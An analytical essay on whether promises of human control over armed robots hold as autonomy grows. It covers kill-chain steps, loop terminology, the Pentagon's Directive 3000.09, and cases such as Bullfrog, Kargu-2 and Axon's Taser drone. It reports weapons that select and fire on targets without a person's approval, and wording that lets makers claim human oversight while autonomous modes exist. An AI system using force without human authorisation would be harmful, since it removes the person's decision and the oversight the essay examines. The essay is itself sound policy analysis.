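# Promises of human control over robots that can use force, and whether they hold as autonomy increases

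## Force decisions and the places a person can hold in them

An armed robot is a machine that moves or aims by itself or under remote control and carries something for hurting people or destroying objects. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from a Stockholm peace research institute, covers air defence systems, active protection systems (which shoot down rockets and shells heading for a vehicle), robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears. Police forces and security firms use robots too, and a robot that carries a camera can also carry a less-lethal weapon, such as a Taser or a pepper-ball launcher, which is meant to stop or hurt a person without killing them.

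Companies that build robots capable of using force often promise that a person will always decide when a robot uses it. Whether they can keep that promise as the robots become more autonomous depends first on what "decide" covers. Using force involves a series of smaller acts, and a person can perform some of them and leave the rest to software.

A force decision is a decision that a robot will use physical force, lethal or not, against a particular person or object. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the selection of the target to the weapon's effect on it.

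Many robots push, cut or strike without anybody making a force decision. When a factory arm moving a car door hits a worker who reached into its path, nobody chose him as a target. Safety engineering deals with such accidents by setting how fast the arm may move near people and whether it stops when it touches one. A surgical robot does cut a person on purpose, but for his benefit and normally with his consent. These cases differ from the use of a weapon in their purpose, though the hardware can be the same. A guard who used the factory arm to pin an intruder to the floor would be making a force decision.

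### From sensor to shot

Take a wheeled patrol robot that guards a depot at night. It has cameras, a loudspeaker, a launcher for pepper balls and a radio link to an operator in a control room. A man climbs the fence. Before a pepper ball hits him, several things have to happen:

1. Detect. A sensor registers that something is moving by the fence.
2. Identify. A person or a program works out that it is a man, and that he doesn't work there.
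3. Select. Out of everyone in view, he becomes the one to fire at.
4. Authorise. Force against him gets a yes.
5. Release. The launcher fires, at one moment and not another.
6. Abort. Somebody or something calls it off. This can happen at any point until the ball leaves the launcher, and again between one ball and the next.

Soldiers call a sequence like this the kill chain, and they divide it into steps in various ways. The distinction between identifying and selecting matters most here. A camera program can identify ten people in the yard without selecting any of them as a target for a pepper ball.

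Machines already do a good deal of this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on a law and security site, describes several current weapons. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can recognise and track targets on their own. In June 2025 Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. The operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after it lost the radio signal, rank targets with its own camera software and detonate on impact. Engineers call the last part of this terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon to its target over the final stretch, often after the link is lost. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had a narrower form of it, in which a pilot flew the weapon and gave up control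 only for the final dive.

Some weapons also select their own targets. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters without a person choosing the particular transmitter. Radar is easy to pick out because it emits radio signals. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that went into use in February 2025, can reportedly select targets with AI and attack them without an operator. That account deserves some caution because it rests on intelligence from Ukraine, the side under attack. But the Harpy alone shows that a weapon can go from detection to release without a person.

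A weapon doesn't need to be intelligent to act without human control. In remarks published by CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre compared such a weapon to the chess computer Deep Blue, which played on its own without being aware of anything. Another article, in Just Security, explicitly separates how complex a machine is from how much control a person has over it. A tripwire, for example, is very simple, but nobody controls whom it hits.

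Authorisation differs from the other steps because software tends to make it unnecessary rather than perform it. Somebody switches the machine on, and that one act has to count as approval for whatever the machine fires at afterwards. The operator and the robot can both have the ability to abort. The operator can have a stop button while the robot has its own rule to hold fire, for example when it loses track of its target.

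### One robot, five arrangements

The usual terms describe the person's place relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The depot's owner could run the same patrol robot in at least five ways, and these terms fit some better than others.

*The operator aims and fires.* She drives the robot to the fence with a joystick, puts the crosshairs on the man and pulls the trigger. This is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot and its weapon directly from a distance. She makes the whole force decision, and the robot is no more responsible for it than any other tool. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a human operator. Public debate often wrongly treats any uncrewed system as autonomous.

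*The operator approves each shot.* Now the robot patrols by itself, finds the man, draws a box around him on her screen and aims. It cannot fire until she presses a button, and she must press it again for each further ball. This is a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot use force until a person approves that engagement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes a similar definition from Human Rights Watch, in which robots deliver force "only with a human command".

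The operator made the force decision here too, but she made it about a man whom software had marked with a box. If the label under the box reads "intruder" but he is the night electrician, she needs some way to find that out before she presses the button. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) puts informed, conscious decisions first among the conditions for real control, and pressing a button can fall well short of that.

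*The operator approves a target and the robot picks the moment.* She taps a man on her screen. The robot follows him and fires when it has a clear shot, which may be two seconds or two minutes later. A human is still in the loop by the definition, since she approved this specific engagement and decided whom the robot would hit.

The problem is the two-minute delay between her approval and the use of force. If he sits down and puts up his hands after the first minute, her reason for approving is gone, but her approval still stands. The delay hardly matters for a missile on its way to a ship, because the target will still be a ship when the missile arrives. But force against a person is usually justified by what he is doing at the time. So it is fair to say that she made the force decision only if her approval expires quickly, or if she keeps watching and has a working abort button.

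*The operator watches with a veto.* The robot selects the man, aims and shows the operator a four-second countdown, then fires unless she stops it. A human is "on the loop" when the machine can use force by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Whether she made the decision depends on what she was doing during those four seconds. If she looked at the man, thought it over and let the countdown run, she made a decision, though it required no action from her. If she was looking at another robot's camera, no person made a decision about this man, and the software applied a rule that somebody had written earlier. The two cases look identical from the outside, and the log will show "no veto" for both.

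The veto may also come too late for the first shot. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, use the term for weapons that have to fire faster than a person can react. According to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, which covers their work, the person can stop only future firing. That is tolerable for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, where a false alarm wastes some ammunition, but a pepper ball fired at a man's face can injure him before anyone uses the veto. When Human Rights Watch set out its loop terms in 2012, it anticipated this problem by counting a weapon as effectively out of the loop if human supervision was too limited.

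*The operator activates the robot for an area and a period.* She sets it to cover the yard from ten at night to six in the morning, then goes home. The human is out of the loop, meaning that once activated, the robot uses force with no person able to approve or stop the engagement in time. When she activates it, she cannot know whether it will hit anyone, or whom or when.

By the definition used here, no person made the force decision, because a force decision is about a particular person and she had none in mind. One could object that she decided in advance, much as someone who sets a trap decides to injure whoever steps in it. She should be held responsible for that reason, but it doesn't show that anyone considered this man before the robot fired at him. Most people who hear the promise that a person will always decide would take it to mean that someone had.

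The objection is stronger when the area is smaller and the period shorter. If she knows that one burglar is locked in a storeroom and switches the robot on for ninety seconds, activating it is very close to choosing him. Switching it on in a yard for eight hours is much less like choosing a target. The positions differ by degree, and Popular Science makes the same point about Scharre and Horowitz's categories.

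DiNapoli goes further and argues that the loop has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex. The argument has some merit. When one operator controls one robot, it is fairly easy to say where she stands in relation to the loop. But if a program on a server monitors forty cameras, ranks the people in view and sends the robot to the top-ranked person, an operator who approves the shot is in the loop for the launcher but has no part in the ranking. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, proposes to treat software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The loop terms are still useful because companies and governments use them all the time, but they work best when applied to each step of the chain separately.

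### The Pentagon's definitions

The other common vocabulary comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on the subject, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so a pepper-ball launcher on an army robot would fall under it. It does not bind a private depot or a city police force, but they and the companies that sell to them can borrow its terms.

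In the 2023 text an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Between them sits the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose design gives operators the ability to step in and end an engagement. Applied to the patrol robot, the two vocabularies line up like this:

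| What the operator does | Loop term | Category in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and fires | Teleoperation | Remotely operated platform |
| Approves each shot | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves a target; the robot picks the moment | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Watches with a veto | On the loop | Autonomous (operator-supervised) |
| Activates it for an area and a period | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

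The row with the veto causes the most confusion. In ordinary speech, a weapon that a person watches and can stop is under human control and therefore not autonomous. The Pentagon counts it as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input. The person can veto an attack, but the weapon does not wait for approval. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), made this point soon after the first version of the Pentagon's directive came out. Summaries still blur it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones, although the directive counts supervised weapons of this kind as autonomous too. A company can therefore say accurately that a human is always on the loop of its robot,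 even if the robot is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

The definition of a supervised weapon has another weakness. The U.S. Department of Defense requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so some damage may occur first, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

"In the loop" and "semi-autonomous" don't quite match either, although people use them as synonyms. A human in the loop approves every engagement, whereas the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group once and let the weapon engage its members. The directive's examples of a group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks; a general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. For the patrol robot, "those three people at the gate" would count as a group, but "anyone in the yard" would not. The robot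 could therefore hit all three people after one tap on the screen, timing each shot itself, and still be semi-autonomous.

Groups can also scatter. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance flight has found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to seek cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem would be worse with people, since the three at the gate could run into a crowd and, unlike tanks, have no hull numbers to identify them.

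The word "intended" also matters because the semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to something after launch. Such a missile stays in the class because its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in front of the seeker when it switches on. The missile itself cannot tell the selected ship from another ship. Much of the human control therefore lies in how people use the weapon, and a buyer can change that without modifying the missile.

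Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon which could be autonomous is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. That seems right as a description of practice, but it may be too generous as a reading of the directive. For deciding which weapons need approval from senior officials, the directive classes those with both modes of operation as autonomous, even if the owner leaves the autonomous mode switched off.

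Outsiders often cannot tell from the model of a drone whether it was operating autonomously or under human control. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link between the operator and the munition. Some analysts took this to be a fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

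None of these categories forbids a weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, without requiring manual control. On that reading, the person who assigns the patrol robot to the yard for eight hours might have exercised enough judgment without making a force decision about anyone, provided she had good reason to expect only armed raiders there.

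### Dallas, 2016

All the definitions so far measure how much of the deciding a person does, so a case in which a person did all of it is a useful test of how much these definitions resolve.

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people. During the standoff that followed, police killed him by detonating an explosive on a remotely controlled robot. In the Associated Press report *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, Har and Lauer (2022) call this the first time that police killed a suspect with a robot.

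By the terms above, people made the whole force decision in Dallas. The robot was teleoperated. People identified the man, selected him, authorised the killing and chose the moment, and they could have called it off until the charge exploded. The case meets the standard that "a human always decides" better than most of the weapons in this section, though that is not all one could ask of an armed robot.

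People still argued about it, for good reasons. An explosive is a strange weapon for police, who normally have to use no more force than it takes to stop a threat. A robot's operator, sitting behind cover, also cannot say that his own life was in danger, as an officer who shoots a gunman often can. Defenders can answer that this gunman had already killed five people and might have killed anyone who went in after him, and that keeping officers out of the line of fire is a good reason to use a robot. The same argument started again in 2022, when San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3, in an initial vote, to let police use robots armed with explosives in extreme situations. Those robots were also remote-controlled.

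Both sides in that quarrel agree on who was in control. They disagree about whether those people should have acted as they did, and what rules should have bound them. A company's promise of a human decision doesn't settle that, and can't be expected to. The promise rules out force used without anyone considering the target, but it doesn't stop a person from giving a bad order. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as war. If that happens, police will face both risks with the same machine.

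## What developers promise, and what the wording leaves open

Companies promise human control in at least six forms, and each forbids something different. The example of the depot patrol robot shows how much each promise would still allow.

| The company promises that | The patrol robot could still |
|---|---|
| nobody will arm it | follow the man and shine a light on him for a guard with a gun |
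| a person approves every use of force | pick him out and label him an intruder |
| a person approves lethal force | fire pepper balls at him by itself |
| a person supervises | fire unless the operator stops it in time |
| a person stays responsible | fire while nobody is watching |
| it follows the customer's rules | do whatever the depot's owner allows |

Real promises tend to mix these forms, and the exact words matter.

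The promise never to arm a robot is the simplest, because software can't take over the decision to fire if the robot has no weapon. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, says its terms of sale "explicitly prohibit using our products as weapons, or to enable weapons". Customers also may not use the robots to harm or intimidate people or animals. The company still wants police and military customers, and it lists bomb inspection and search and rescue among Spot's jobs. It's unclear how much the word "enable" covers. The ban would seem to apply to a Spot that marks targets for a gun on another vehicle, but it's harder to tell whether it applies to one that goes into a house and shows armed officers where a suspect is hiding.

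In 2022 Axon, the company that makes the Taser, promised that "use-of-force decisions will be made by an authenticated and authorized human operator" for a drone it planned to build, according to Police Magazine. The promise covered all uses of force, which matters because the drone was to carry a Taser, and a promise limited to lethal force would have allowed it to shock people without a human decision. Axon has also pledged never to build "lethal" drones, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). But the company's former ethics advisers counted death among the risks of an electroshock weapon, so that pledge needs a definition of "lethal".

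Axon's wording also pairs the decision to use force with responsibility for it, though a person can accept responsibility without making the decision. The operator in the 2022 promise must have agreed to take legal and moral responsibility for any force. *Innovating Responsibly*, a page of Axon's company principles, says robots "should never make autonomous decisions regarding the use of force" and that the people who do decide take full responsibility. A promise of responsibility alone would be much weaker, because the owner of the depot could accept full responsibility for his robot and still be asleep when it uses force. An operator who has agreed in advance to take the blame may also take some of it off the manufacturer, which could be part of the clause's appeal to a company that sells weapons.

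Some wordings commit a company to very little. Axon's 2026 article *What does AI mean for the future of public safety* recommends "Keeping humans firmly in the loop for critical decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical. The article covers AI in police work generally, including report writing and translation, so it would be unfair to read it as a retreat from what Axon promised about drones. But a buyer concerned about weapons would need a statement that addresses them specifically.

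A developer that promises to follow the customer's rules leaves the customer to decide how much control people keep. TechSpot reports that Allen Control Systems, a Texas company that makes a robotic gun called Bullfrog, says it designed the gun to comply with accepted rules of engagement and the laws of war. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when its troops may fire. The company would keep its promise whether those orders require a person to approve each engagement or allow the gun to fire by itself at anything in a certain area of the sky.

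### Six questions to put to a promise

A vague promise isn't proof of bad faith, since no single sentence can cover every weapon and situation. Six questions bring out most of what the wording leaves open:

1. Which step does the person control? She may choose the target, approve the shot, fire the weapon herself or only be able to call it off. Companies describe all of these as human control.
2. Which weapons and targets does the promise cover? A rule about shooting people doesn't cover shooting at a drone that is flying over people.
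3. What exceptions does it have? Self-defence, a lost radio link and government customers are the likely ones.
4. Does it bind customers and later versions? The company can keep its word on the robot it ships, and the owner can then change the settings.
5. Is the autonomous mode absent, or only switched off?
6. Who can check?

A robot that has no mode for firing without an operator is easy to confuse with one that has the mode switched off, because the two behave the same in normal use. Suppose two patrol robots each fire a launcher only when an operator presses a button. On the first, the button closes the firing circuit, and the software has no way to close it. On the second, the software can fire the launcher without the button, but a setting makes it wait for the operator. If the owner runs short of operators, he can change the setting on the second robot in a few seconds, but he would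 have to rebuild the first.

A promise of human control is hard to check because someone who watches a robot fire can't see whether a person approved the shot. Checking would take the robot's logs or software, or a test in which the operator withholds approval to see whether the robot fires anyway. The buyer can usually demand such a test, but the people the robot might be used against usually can't.

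### Bullfrog

Bullfrog is a 300-pound robotic mount that aims a standard machine gun. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a mobile air defence system that rides on two off-road vehicles and relies heavily on jamming. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) explains its appeal in terms of cost. In the war with Iran, American forces have had to defend themselves against drones that can cost about $35,000, and some of their interceptor missiles cost around $4 million. Bullfrog's maker, Allen Control Systems, claims a cost per kill as low as $10. The Marines' first contract, worth $6.2 million, is for a prototype, but the Army and Navy already use Bullfrog.

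According to TechSpot, Bullfrog detects, identifies, tracks and acquires a target by itself, then presents it to an operator, who must approve firing. The company has sometimes made the software's role sound smaller. When Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, asked about a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, the company said the resolution wouldn't affect it because it automates only the aiming and humans stay "in full control". But the software also finds targets, identifies them and presents them to the operator, which is more than aiming.

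It's also unclear how much one approval covers. TechSpot writes that a person authorises each shot, but that can't be literally true of a gun that fires up to 850 rounds a minute. The operator presumably approves a burst, or all the shots needed to bring down one drone. According to Defense and Munitions, the company reported kills on all seven drones within range at an exercise called Project Convergence. A buyer would want to know whether those kills took seven approvals or one.

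The promise is less clear when the target is a person. Allen Control Systems markets its Bullfrog gun for use against drones, but the company's footage shows it switching from aerial objects to ground targets. The company then contacted The Register, a technology news site, to clarify that Bullfrog can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight. A representative said that the gun has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants".

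That sentence has two different readings, depending on who designates the targets. If the operator does, it means that Bullfrog won't fire even at a target she has marked until she gives the order. If the company does, by keeping a list of protected targets that includes people, the protections may not apply to drones at all. The word "oversight" doesn't settle which reading is right, since a person with a veto also oversees the gun. The company could have ruled out the weaker readings by writing that Bullfrog never fires at anything until an operator approves that engagement.

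There is good evidence that the autonomous mode exists. In August 2024 the company showed Bullfrog at a US Defense Department event in Indiana. Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system* presents it as the department's only counter-drone system capable of "executing the full detect, track, identify, and defeat kill chain autonomously". *Allen Control Systems Demonstrates Autonomous Drone Targeting and Destruction* (McNabb, 2024) describes the event in similar terms. In a Wired interview quoted by Futurism, Brice Cooper, the company's chief strategy officer, called the system "fully autonomous-capable" and said the company was "just waiting for the government to determine its needs". Futurism adds that the gun still needed human approval before it could fire.

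Other accounts differ on how the gun works in service. *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, an article by Eric B on a firearms blog, lists autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says that an operator authorises every engagement. Sengupta describes looser control in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, published by Janes, a publisher of defence information. He calls Bullfrog "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which would usually mean that the operator has only a veto. Both accounts are by journalists, who confuse the loop terms as often as other people do. The company's own wording carries more weight, and Allen Control Systems calls Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system" in its July 2026 announcement of the Marine Corps deal.

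Most likely, Bullfrog can fire by itself, its software currently prevents it from doing so, and the company would consider changing this if the US government asked. Defence companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy, and "autonomous" in an advertisement may mean little more than that the gun aims itself, but it would be odd to build software protections against autonomous fire into a gun that couldn't fire autonomously. If Bullfrog can fire by itself, the label in the announcement may be correct, because a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09's rules on which weapons need senior approval.

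American policy doesn't bind the gun's foreign buyers. Sengupta reports that Allen Control Systems has also sold Bullfrog to the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, in a contract that includes operator training, technical assistance and maintenance. The company will therefore keep servicing those guns after delivery, and could keep the approval step in place if the contract allows. Its statement about software protections leaves open whether every customer gets the same ones.

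The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has approved Bullfrog, so officials have presumably had the chance to check what happens when an operator doesn't press the button. Everyone else has to rely on the company's videos and statements.

### Kargu-2

STM's claim that an operator controls each Kargu-2 strike from start to finish is hard to reconcile with the 2021 United Nations report on Libya. The investigators wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator. STM's claim would be false for any strike made without a link, because the operator couldn't have approved the final attack or called it off. But the weapons may have had a link even if they didn't need one.

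So STM's statement could be honest. The company may be describing how it means customers to use the drone, while the investigators described what its software allowed. The lack of a link to an operator also wouldn't prove that the drone chose its own targets, because a person could have picked a convoy beforehand and left only the last stretch of the flight to the software, as the Ukrainian operators did in June 2025.

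The drone's logs could settle this, if they still exist, but the wreckage probably couldn't, because the airframe looks the same either way. The force that launched the drone and the company that built it are most likely to have the logs, and neither has much reason to publish them. Other people have less reason to trust a promise about how a weapon works when only its maker and user can find out whether the promise was kept.

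### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's promise has fewer gaps in its wording than the one for Bullfrog, though it ran into trouble for other reasons. The promise covers all force, lists no exceptions and requires the system to identify the operator.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had described the idea in a 2019 book, using the scenario of a gunman opening fire in a daycare centre. An algorithm locates the gunshots by sound and releases a small drone, whose camera software looks for muzzle flashes. Police then fire the drone's Taser remotely. The Markup reports that all of this could happen within two seconds of the first gunfire. Software would detect the shooting and do most of the work of identifying the shooter, and the officer would have a fraction of those two seconds to decide whether to fire. In 2022 Axon set a less extreme goal of incapacitating a shooter in under 60 seconds, which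 leaves a person some time to look at the screen.

Smith told Defense One (2021) that Axon had to settle its "laws of robotics" before it sent Taser drones out on American streets. The first law would be that an authenticated human has to be in control. He thought the drones were perhaps three years away.

Axon asked its AI ethics board of twelve academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials about a pilot study with the police. The board considered the idea for more than a year and drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead. Axon would never release a drone with an autonomous weapon, and police departments would first have to get approval from legislators, among other safeguards, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that worked with the board. Even with these safeguards, the members voted eight to four against the pilot.

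Less than three weeks later, Axon announced that it would develop the drone anyway. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith proposed the drones as a way to stop school shootings. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, quotes him calling for "a robust public discussion" about introducing them into schools. The board had never considered that use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public before consulting the board. The company planned to have a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full product in 2024.

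Nine of the twelve members resigned. They objected to the drone's dependence on surveillance, and to Axon offering it as an answer to mass shootings when they saw far less harmful ones. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, they also wrote that the announcement "bypassed Axon's commitment to consult" its own board. They didn't accuse Axon of wanting drones that would decide for themselves, because both sides agreed that drones shouldn't.

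That commitment matters for judging the promise of human control. Consulting the board again would have taken a few weeks, and Axon skipped it when it was in a hurry. This shows that a company can sincerely hold a principle and still drop the procedure meant to protect it. It doesn't show that Axon would also give up human control, which would be a much bigger step and would probably put off police customers as well as critics.

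Axon paused the programme after the resignations. Smith said in a statement published by Government Fleet that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product, and it's a long way off". But Axon left the idea open. In April 2023 it still saw room for less-lethal equipment on robots "on a longer time horizon", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of these machines can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September, a spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage of research and that Axon had no product for sale.

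Axon argues for continuing on the grounds that police would use the drones instead of guns. It estimated that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone in 57 per cent of the fatal police shootings in a Washington Post database, but it didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked. The former board members worried that police might instead use force more often. A remote operator sees people as figures on a screen, and a team often makes the decision together, so each member may feel less responsible. A promise that a human will decide doesn't address this worry, which is about how humans act when the weapon is far away.

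By late 2026 Axon had not announced a Taser drone for sale. The business overview in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taser devices and drones as separate products. On 5 November 2026 Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, an American drone maker, and became the only seller of its drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Police send these drones ahead of officers to look at a scene. Axon says more than 28 million Americans live within two miles of a dock from which one can take off. Axon doesn't mention arming the drones in its announcement of the deal.

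Nobody has been able to test Axon's promise, because Axon doesn't sell the product it covers. The deal brings a test closer, since Axon now sells both the Taser and a large fleet of remotely operated drones. It also still states on its principles page that less-lethal tools on remotely operated vehicles "can help save lives". If Axon ever combines the two, police departments will have to find out whether the approval step is part of the firing circuit or a setting in the software.

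It's unclear who else would check. In September 2022 Axon replaced the ethics board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it describes as independent but which an Axon executive vice president leads. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and found that the old board's reports had disappeared from the site. According to the 2026 annual report, the council gives the directors insight, helps with product reviews and develops training material, which may be useful but isn't inspection. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares asked shareholders to vote to end the project, partly because Smith hadn't committed to heeding the new council.

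### The 2022 open letter

The best-known pledge in the robotics industry is about whether robots are armed, not whether a human decides when they fire. Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree made it in an October 2022 open letter, "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". A company that mounted a gun on its robot and had a person aim and fire every shot would break this pledge but satisfy Axon's principle.

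Videos of guns on walking robots prompted the open letter. Private individuals had strapped weapons to commercially available robots, some of them from companies that later signed. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the full text. The signatories promise not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others who do. They also call on lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

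The signatories' promises about their customers are softer. They will review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible" and "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but they don't commit to installing any. The letter sets no penalty for breaking the pledge and names nobody to monitor compliance. Boston Dynamics goes further in its terms of sale, which make arming a Spot robot a breach of contract. Only Boston Dynamics can enforce those terms, however, and an outsider who thinks the company itself has broken the pledge can only complain in public.

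The companies write in the letter that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Read literally, this only means that the signatories aren't criticising the weapons governments already have. It doesn't permit them to arm their own general-purpose robots for a government, and a company that did so would still be breaking the main promise. The sentence has caused some confusion, though. NPR's *Some leading robot makers are pledging not to weaponize them* (2022) and other reports mention it prominently, and a reader can easily take it for permission to arm robots for armies and police. The wording is loose enough that a company wanting a large military contract could try to argue for that reading.

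The phrase "general-purpose" probably leaves a bigger gap, since a robot designed as a weapon from the start isn't general-purpose. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter but pointed this out within days. Catherine Connolly notes in the campaign's *Robotics industry takes a stand* that the pledge doesn't rule out work with militaries or police on other kinds of robots. The pledge also leaves signatories free to sell unarmed robots for surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers.

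Connolly's main example is Hyundai, the South Korean group that owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, announced that it was developing a legged robot for counter-terrorism missions that would combine "unmanned weapon systems and advanced autonomous technologies". In the same announcement, it said it had based a different military robot, with both legs and wheels, on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Neither project clearly breaks the pledge. Hyundai Rotem didn't sign it, and Connolly doesn't claim that the robot based on Spot carries a weapon. But Boston Dynamics promised not to support others in arming its robots or its software, so it is fair to ask what it shares with Hyundai Rotem, though the letter doesn't require it to answer.

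The letter also does little to stop people like those in the videos, who bought ordinary robots and attached the guns themselves. Reviewing customers before a sale can only catch a buyer who admits what he is planning. A feature that prevented a robot from walking with a rifle on its back might have stopped some of the people in the videos, but the companies promised only to explore such features.

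## Reasons for requiring a person's decision, and which of them expire as machines improve

How long a promise of human control is likely to last depends largely on why the company made it. A company that requires a person's decision because its software mistakes rakes for rifles can drop the requirement once the software improves, but better software doesn't remove the reason if the company thinks no machine should decide to shoot anyone.

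Supporters of human control mostly give four reasons: a person can catch the machine's mistakes, the law requires judgment, someone has to answer for the harm, and a machine shouldn't decide to kill a human being. People often treat these as one reason, because all four support requiring a person's decision as long as the machines perform poorly.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

The simplest argument has three premises:

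1. Software that picks targets makes mistakes, including some that a person wouldn't make.
2. A person who looks before the robot fires will catch a good share of them.
3. This prevents more harm than the delay and the person's own mistakes cause.

The first premise is plausible for close-range fighting. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context to work out which, while software only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less for them to misidentify.

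Ramos's own experience makes the other two premises harder to believe. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have prevented this by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he would still leave the decision to a person. The story is good evidence for giving an officer such software, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decision. That depends on whether officers overrule good advice more often than they catch bad advice.

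The main objection is that all three premises compare people with machines, and machines are improving. Ramos replies that AI "structurally cannot replace" a human in ground combat, because it computes and doesn't judge. He may be right about every machine built soon. But a robot wouldn't have to understand a street as a soldier does to shoot fewer of the wrong people there, and trials could show that it shot fewer.

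### Judgment and the law

In war, the people who plan an attack have to tell civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Much of this depends on context. For example, sensors can't measure how much a bridge matters to next week's offensive, so somebody has to weigh its military value against the harm to people living beside it. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments, according to Anews. If they can't, whoever uses the weapon has to make sure that a person does.

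The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies this argument mainly to weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects a soldier from the moment he is wounded or surrenders, and a weapon that misses the change may kill him unlawfully. Tanks and warships pose much less of this risk because they're military by nature. But a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. The legal argument is therefore much weaker against a gun like Bullfrog when it shoots at drones than when it aims at people.

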